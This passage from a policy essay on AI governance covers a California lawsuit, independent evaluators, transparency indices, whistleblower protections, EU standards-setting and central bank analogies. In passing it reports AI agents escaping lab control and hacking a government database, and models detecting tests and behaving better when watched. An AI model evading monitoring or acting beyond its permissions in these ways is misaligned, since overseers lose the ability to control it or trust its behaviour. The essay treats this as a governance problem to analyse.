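Bonta also alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He had served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the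 suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Four non-profit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It relies on news stories for these incidents, which suggests that the disclosure laws had produced little information outsiders could use.

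### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Evaluators have usually had a few weeks with a nearly finished model. With an employee's access, they could look at models a lab never releases, read logs of failed tests and ask engineers what went wrong. Such access might have let them notice OpenAI's escaped agents before Hugging Face did.

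Such access would also let evaluators see how a model behaves in everyday work inside the company. Ordinary tests cannot show this reliably, because models can often detect that they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and may behave better as a result.

The weak point is the evaluators' independence. Landemore and Tang object that the labs hire the evaluators and write the thresholds they apply. The labs' pledges are also still not legally binding, so a lab could end the evaluators' access after an unwelcome finding. Compulsory testing, which Amodei called for in November, would remove that option.

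Evaluators may also be lenient with companies that pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, so it could have lost a very good customer by auditing honestly. After Enron collapsed the next year, Congress restricted the other work that auditors could sell to their clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms. METR, a leading AI evaluator, avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

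An evaluator also has to be free to publish. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and said that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Readers had no way to check whether they had removed anything important. Evaluators can sometimes speak to legislators instead. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

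The director of the National Security Agency currently both sets the standard for a covered model in the federal government's secret reviews and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they rely on defence contracts, so they would not be independent of the government. A levy on all frontier labs, paid to a body that chose the evaluators, would reduce dependence on both the labs and the government.

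### Measures of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Changes in the questions and in the companies covered may explain part of the fall, but Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31.

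The index measures whether a company discloses information, not whether that information is true or usable. A lab with dangerous models could also score highly. IBM, the most open company in the index, does not make frontier models and so had less to hide.

Rost's April 2026 study measures something closer to public control. It grades six arrangements on criteria that include legitimacy and accountability. It defines legitimacy as whether the people bound by decisions get public reasons they could reasonably accept, and it uses Bovens's three conditions for accountability.

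| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for criminal sentencing in US states | Strained | Strained |
| FDA rules for medical AI | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate |
| Frontier labs' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

The European Parliament approved the AI Act, but Rost marks it down because providers assess many of their own systems and most member states were late to name the authorities to enforce it. He gives the labs the lowest grade for accountability because they report on themselves and nobody could penalise them for weakening their commitments. That judgement was fair in April but looks slightly too harsh now, because Bonta has shown that a state can at least demand answers and sue.

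Rost also suggests that disclosure helps less as AI becomes more capable. A court could order a company that sells sentencing software to reveal its secret method, but publishing everything a lab knows about a frontier model would not reveal how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring. His six cases can't establish the pattern, because the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions, as he acknowledges. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect because they can count centrifuges, while a test of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

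### Employees who speak out

Staff often know about a problem before any evaluator does, but they may lose a lot by revealing it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, current and former staff argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. A California Assembly analysis quotes the letter as background to the state's legislation.

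SB 53 partly answers this complaint. It protects an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

But the protection excludes contractors and covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the late changes that narrowed these protections, but Wiener said he could not recall the details, and a legislative committee supplied only letters from organisations and companies.

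The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission also runs an online tool that lets lab employees report anonymously.

Some employees resign publicly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

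People who resign give up pay and influence, so their warnings deserve more weight than an anonymous complaint. These warnings usually contain a judgement but few facts that others can check, partly because the people who resign are still bound by confidentiality. Outsiders also don't hear from colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed because they were not worried. Robinson's departure is more informative than most, since lawmakers and journalists rely on the kind of report he used to write. It also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic to write such reports.

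Employees risk less by signing a petition than by whistleblowing, and a petition shows how widely they share a concern. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to support an international slowdown. That is too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled researchers, but legislators cannot learn from the petition what is wrong at any particular lab.

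### When disclosure takes the place of accountability

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and media, argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. People can see inside a system without understanding it. A company can publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. Disclosure can also leave individuals to read the documents, work out what they mean and protect themselves. If those in power face no consequences for what disclosure reveals, it may change nothing and still make them look accountable.

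Much of this applies to AI labs. Some of Anthropic's reports on its models run to more than 200 pages, which few legislators will read. In a 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on another regulator's code as proof of compliance, which went further towards replacing accountability than long reports do.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it is often the first step towards stronger rules. The Carnegie writers say that acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible start. They expect California to need more than SB 53. Their argument is persuasive if legislators use the evidence, but Ananny and Crawford's criticism would apply if the state collected reports for years and never acted on them.

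Disclosure can also help attackers. A detailed account of how a lab protects its model weights would be useful to a thief, and a published safety test may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise it. SB 53 allows labs to redact their public documents for security or to protect trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, as long as officials sometimes ask to see the original. They must also guard it well, since a government archive of weaknesses in frontier models would be an attractive target.

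Disclosure can also hurt the reputation of the more careful company. Suppose two labs each lose control of their models 100 times in a year. One monitors its models closely and reports 80 incidents, while the other barely monitors its own and reports 10. A newspaper would probably call the first lab more dangerous, and that lab's executives might decide to monitor less closely.

In American aviation, pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names and publishes what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes violations, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional one if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could treat near misses the same way. A technical body would receive the reports, and a separate agency would punish labs that hid incidents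 or ignored earlier warnings.

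## Who writes the technical standards

Incident reports and outside tests are of little use until somebody decides what counts as a failure. Legislators often leave that open. Under the EU's AI Act, the risk remaining in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be "acceptable", and the system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify what that level is or how to justify it. A committee is supposed to supply the detail in a technical standard, and regulators then presume that a company that follows the standard is obeying the law.

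Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool that picks exactly those 600 people makes no errors but selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. It would pass a standard that measured bias by error rates and probably fail one that compared selection rates. An engineer can calculate both figures, but engineering does not show which matters more. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by James Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, includes an outline of the EU's bias standard. The outline lists a part called "Measures of bias", to which Davenport added "help welcomed".

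### From a request to a presumption

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission chose CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee 21 handles AI. The route has six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request. It made the first one for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025.
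2. Experts in the committee's five working groups write a draft. Commission officials attend and advise, but do not draft.
3. National standards bodies put the draft out for public comment, known as the enquiry, and say whether they support it.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

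Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show by other means that it meets the law. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The committee is far behind schedule. In October 2025 its parent bodies allowed urgent drafts to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on those drafts would then wait for the next version. This saves time but delays fixes for any real problems the comments identified.

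By early December 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, had clearly completed the whole route. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a provider must keep. Its formal vote closed in June, according to CEN's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which also offers the text for sale. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything," which overstates the role of a standard that mainly supports one article of the Act.

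The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging went out for enquiry only in May 2026. The catalogue lists planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*). The committee has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but not the one on risk management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents and 35 in development.

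The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in most cases from August 2026 to December 2027. Its preamble lists late standards among its reasons, along with member states' slowness in setting up enforcement. Elected legislators approved the postponement, but partly because private committees had missed their deadlines, and companies that preferred a later start had people on those committees.

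### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members and their employers. Their code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal who said what in a meeting without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who described themselves as members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports what it found:

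| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four people in the sample of 143. The sample may exaggerate industry's share, because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn. It was also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts above 200 at the time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the number at over 1,000, including contributors to the national bodies.

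The results of a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025 seem to contradict the campaigners' count. In its reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission cited them as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because if the 24 consultants called themselves independents, up to 89 of the 143 people (62%) would count as outside industry. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

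A headcount is a poor measure of influence because national bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to voice similar opinions, and they turned out to have the same line manager. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

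Four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, have a right to take part and receive EU money for it, but they have no vote. The trade unions' federation gets about €366,000 a year to cover standards of every kind, from machinery to AI. Still, the small firms' organisation convenes the working group on risk management, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every group.

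Industry has not won every argument. Large American companies wanted the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to job applicants against its own profits. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the AI Act, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and that some of its sources suspected the large companies wanted a delay.

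### Rights questions in private hands

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two scholars of technology law, anticipated much of this in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, consumer groups lacked the means to take part fully, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

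The EU has used harmonised standards since 1985 for products such as toys and medical devices. Deciding how fast a toy may burn involves a value judgement, but nearly everyone wants the same thing from a toy. People disagree much more about what counts as fair treatment in hiring or policing. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union federation accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex, but objects that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations".

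In practice the committee may avoid such decisions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* notes that European standards bodies typically stay away from hard normative questions. They prefer to prescribe a process, and Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, admitted that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A standard might require a company to look for bias in five steps without setting a limit on how much bias is acceptable. The company that the law was meant to restrain would then set the limit that Parliament had left to the committee. For most high-risk systems, the company also carries out its own assessment.

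The Commission's review could prevent this. Its checklist calls for standards clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with tests that others can reproduce. But a strict reviewer would push the committee to choose a measure and a limit, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to delegating such choices.

### Three meanings of "open"

Supporters of a standard often call it open, which can mean that anyone may help write it, that anyone may read it for free, or that anyone may implement it. The table compares four cases. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data.

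| | May anyone take part? | May anyone read it free? | May anyone implement it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Anyone may comment; national bodies choose experts and vote | On request after citation; otherwise usually for sale | Yes, but patent holders may charge |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Through national bodies | No | Yes, but patent holders may charge |
| NIST's AI framework | Anyone may comment; NIST decides | Yes | Yes |
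| IETF internet standards | Yes, on public mailing lists | Yes | Usually; patent holders may charge |

The IETF does best on participation and has no formal membership. Even there, employees of large technology companies do much of the work, because their employers pay them to do it. Open participation would therefore only partly correct the imbalance on committee 21.

The EU's Court of Justice has improved free access to the text of harmonised standards. In 2016 it held in *James Elliott Construction* that these standards form part of EU law. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that was damaged when stone supplied under a harmonised standard swelled. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld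 the refusal.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law to know their rights and duties. The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright, so CEN's members still sell them. But anyone can now ask the Commission for a cited standard, and since October that should include EN 18286.

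The ruling covers finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's business. In April 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She closed her inquiry on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but made non-binding suggestions for making the drafting more transparent.

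The 2024 ruling was an improvement by the test for authoritarian drift, because it lets more people learn what the rules are. But people gain the right to read a standard for free only when it is too late to change it.

### How the code for frontier models was written

These standards cover high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office ran the process, and independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and an early consultation received 430 submissions. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

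This was much more public than committee 21, where outsiders cannot see who asked for what, but participants did not have equal access. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, criticises this arrangement. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the two groups' conclusion that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on".

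The code's first draft put large-scale discrimination on the list of systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must still look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over how to treat the ones they find.

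Lobbying may have caused the change, but there was also a legal argument for it. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even weak models can discriminate. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and harmful manipulation stayed on the list even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework that spring.

### The American testing centre

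The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity for AI. The closest it has to a national standard-setter for frontier models is a small centre inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

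How easily officials changed the institution matters more than its names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its present tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Those last two tasks will make it hard to persuade other countries that its measurements are neutral.

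The centre's budget is about $10 million a year. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026) compares this with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, over 200 times as much. The centre also answers to the department that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, so an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the secretary would have little protection.

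The centre's written guidance is nevertheless quite open. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Anyone can read the draft for free, while most Europeans don't have the same access to committee 21's working papers. But the threshold that triggers a federal review remains classified.

### Keeping the experts and moving the decision

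The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that standards need people who know how the products work. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair point, since a committee without such people could easily write a logging requirement that no real system could meet.

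Expert rule-making has respectable precedents, and *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* mentions central banking as one. But central bankers work under their own names, pursue an aim set in law, and answer questions from legislators. Committee 21 could become more like them and keep all its engineers if CEN and CENELEC published members' employers and required consultants to name their clients. This is probably the easiest remedy, and the Commission could try to make it a condition of its next request.

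More money for civil society would also help, especially if only five people write a typical standard. The EU pays the four accredited organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year. If a full-time expert cost €150,000 a year, another €3 million a year would pay for twenty. These experts could influence the drafts but would still have no vote, and their independence would depend partly on the Commission that funded them.

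Neither remedy settles who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislatures can set numerical thresholds in law. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the capabilities that bring the strictest duties. Such thresholds quickly become outdated because training keeps getting more efficient. Kornbluh describes a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly that would instead have NIST and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards for each, within six months. That would be faster, but officials would still set the thresholds.

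A legislature could also vote on options that experts had prepared. For hiring tools, the committee might describe two or three measures of bias and the likely effect of each on applicants and employers, and Parliament would choose the measure and the limit. The "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978 is a loose precedent. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of possible discrimination. The tool in the earlier example scores 50%. Engineers would still write and update the test procedure.

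Parliament could not do this for every requirement in 35 documents, so someone would have to pick out the few that involve a serious choice between values. The experts could also steer the vote by leaving out an option, and their estimates of each option's effects would still involve inductive risk. Citizens might help choose which questions go to a vote. However, when Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy for *Governing rapid technological change*, the experts thought greater citizen participation was desirable but less likely to happen.

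## Legislatures, courts and limits on delegated power

Elected politicians already let experts at central banks set interest rates, which affect everybody with a mortgage, a job or savings. In most rich democracies, no minister can overrule those decisions. If this arrangement is compatible with democracy, an independent agency for AI safety might be too.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

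A government that sets interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election, because cheap borrowing creates jobs quickly while prices rise later. Economists use a simple model to show how this temptation can hurt the government itself. Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what people expected brings a benefit of 4, through extra jobs, while inflation of π% does damage of π²/2. If people expect inflation of π<sup>e</sup>, the government's payoff is

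$$4(\pi-\pi^e)-\frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

The government's payoff is highest at 4% inflation, whatever people expect. If they believed a promise of zero inflation, the government could gain 8 by breaking it. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%, and firms set wages and prices to match. Without the surprise, inflation creates no extra jobs and the government suffers damage of 8. It would do better if it could not break its promise, because its payoff would then be zero.

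Independence can therefore help a government achieve its own aims, as van 't Klooster (2019) explains in a review of Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power*. In the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests that a left-wing government made the Bank independent because its opponents would otherwise have benefited from any inflation while it was in office.

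Independent central banks have a mostly good record. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Independence may not be the only cause, since a public that hates inflation will probably both protect its central bank and vote for careful governments. Turkey is a more direct test. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower rates, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. But inflation in Britain reached 11.1% that same month under an independent bank.

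British ministers set the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the governor must write a public letter of explanation when inflation misses it by more than a percentage point. The public can therefore see what the Bank did and get an explanation, but no governor has lost the job over a missed target. Accountability is also weaker for powers the Bank acquired later. After the 2008 financial crisis it bought huge quantities of bonds, which raised the price of assets that rich people own, and nobody had voted on how those gains would be distributed. Van 't Klooster cites the Bank's estimate that this added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of households and £350,000 to that of the wealthiest tenth.

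### Tucker's conditions and an AI safety agency

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise alone doesn't justify making an agency independent, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. He thinks independence is worthwhile when politicians can't convince the public that they will stick to a policy most people support. He adds six other conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. The table gives a rough assessment of how well an AI safety agency would meet these conditions.

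| Tucker's condition | Central bank setting interest rates | AI safety agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, such as 2% inflation | Only for narrow harms, such as mass casualties |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes | Probably for catastrophes, but not for speech or jobs |
| Politicians struggle to commit themselves | Yes | Probably |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Tests are immature, and many experts work for labs |
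| No big choices about distribution, values or political power | Doubtful since 2008 | No, unless its remit is very narrow |
| Legislators can oversee the agency and the policy | Yes | Not yet |
| Prestige can hold officials to the goal | Yes | Possibly, but the labs pay far more |

AI regulation seems to have a commitment problem. Officials can easily promise to block dangerous models before anyone has built one, but they will be tempted to let a model through once a lab has spent billions of dollars on it and a Chinese rival is close behind. A lab that expects this has less reason to spend money on safety. It might take the promise more seriously if it came from an agency whose head did not need to win the next election.

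The goal is harder to set because American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* podcast episode (2026) that these aims conflict. Tucker would make legislators rank such goals. If they give an agency all three without ranking them, they move the political argument somewhere less visible, as The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) says of agencies with conflicting goals.

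Money and Banking discusses the central bank's job of preventing financial crises, which resembles AI safety more closely than controlling inflation does. Tucker suggests that legislators could state how often they would tolerate a crisis. They could likewise tell an AI agency to keep disasters that kill 1,000 people rarer than once in 1,000 years, but they could not check the result for a very long time. Ten years without such a disaster would be 99% likely if the agency met this target, and still 90% likely if the true risk were ten times higher. Legislators would therefore have to monitor other things, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards.

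An agency that weighed job losses against growth, or decided which opinions a chatbot may express, would clearly fail the condition on distribution and values. An agency that only judged whether a model crosses a threshold that legislators set for mass-casualty harms would come much closer to passing, although its decisions could still help one company and ruin another.

Tucker also wants an independent agency to be run by a committee whose members vote, serve long, staggered terms and are not all appointed by the same politician. He wants the agency to publish the principles it will follow, and only elected politicians to be able to extend its powers in an emergency. The White House's unpublished review framework fails at least the requirement to publish principles. Van 't Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions in Tucker's account and doubts that every one is necessary. He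 is probably right, since the central banks Tucker defends do not meet them all. The conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a definition of legitimacy.

US legislators can no longer count on being able to protect officials from dismissal, as Tucker's scheme requires. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials are accountable to the public only if an elected president can remove them. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump wants to remove can stay while her case continues, so the central bank keeps its independence for now.

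Roberts has a point, because voters cannot dismiss a regulator themselves. But they choose a president once every four years on every subject at once, so the election is a weak check on a single decision about an AI model. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, thinks the ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision but weakens the expertise behind it.

An American AI agency would therefore have to rely more on the wording of its statute. In his slides on *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) argues that a specific objective limits how far politicians can change policy by replacing the people in charge.

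### Freedom and the kindly master

Philip Pettit's idea of domination gives a reason to care about that wording even while the people in charge behave well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices. He describes a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order. Pettit rejects defining freedom as the absence of interference, because that would count this slave as free even though the master could interfere tomorrow if his mood changed.

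At the end of September 2026, the chief executives of the AI labs signed a voluntary White House accord that approved regular meetings between them on safety standards. The next morning, the head of the FTC revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Austin points out that the administration could then approve the cooperation it liked and threaten the rest, including any joint slowdown, with antitrust law. The administration did not need to bring a case, because a company that knows it depends on an official's goodwill will be careful what it says.

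Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never abuse takes away almost no freedom. That seems reasonable for a single official you know well, but laws outlast officials. If each election has a 5% chance of producing a government that would abuse a power, the chance that at least one of the next five will is about 23%. People who care only about outcomes therefore also have reason to ask what the worst of those governments could do.

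Pettit argues that a law can limit people without dominating them if they share control over it, as when citizens can contest it in court and vote out those who made it. He therefore does not conclude that the state should be weak. He suggests a "tough luck" test, in which people who lose a political decision should be able to see it as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. A start-up could see a failed safety test as bad luck if it could read the rules and had seen its largest rival fail the same test. A world without AI laws would not pass Pettit's test, because people would then depend on the goodwill of the labs.

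### What a hostile government could do with the law

One way to draft an AI law is to imagine that one's worst political opponents will enforce it.

| Drafting choice | Danger of the broad version | Narrower version | Cost of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Officials count criticism as a "risk" | A list of harms with a threshold | The law misses a danger nobody foresaw |
| Power over the model | Officials dictate its political answers | Power only to delay release | Officials cannot order a quick repair |
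| Duration | The power outlives the danger | An expiry date | A useful law may lapse |
| Judicial review | Officials act first and defend it years later | A prompt hearing at which officials must prove their case | Judges may misread technical evidence |
| Who decides | One loyal official is enough | A second body must approve long delays | Action is slower |

Broad words are hard to avoid entirely. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required "appropriate" safeguards. A commentary in Lawfare accepts that criticisms of such bills are not exactly wrong, but replies that the bills are far better than most AI bills. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei would limit a power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asks for protection against political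 favouritism, but leaves out the most difficult part of the drafting, which is specifying what that protection would be.

The power to dictate content is probably the most dangerous one on the list. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general used an ordinary consumer protection law to demand explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. An official with power to order changes to a model could have ordered the companies to change the chatbots' answers instead of asking for explanations.

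Expiry dates are a limited check on delegated power. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date does force legislators to vote if they want to keep the powers, and it works better if they receive an independent report first.

Splitting authority can also let more dangerous models through. Suppose an official would block 20% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones. If two such officials judged independently and both had to agree to block a model, they would block only 4% of harmless models but only 81% of dangerous ones. A law can avoid much of this trade-off by letting one official impose a short delay and requiring a second body to approve a longer one.

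A weak clause might read:

> The Secretary may restrict any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security, and may require its developer to modify it.

A stronger one might read:

> (1) The Director may delay a model's release once, for up to 30 days, if tests show that release would substantially raise the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people. (2) The Director must give the developer written reasons at once and publish a summary within seven days. (3) Only a court may extend the delay, for up to 90 days at a time, and the Director must prove that the danger remains. (4) The Director may not require a model to express or suppress an opinion. (5) This section expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

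The first clause would let the Secretary order a developer to retrain a model that refused to list protesters, an example from Dwarkesh Patel's worry about vague terms. The second clause doesn't give the Director that power.

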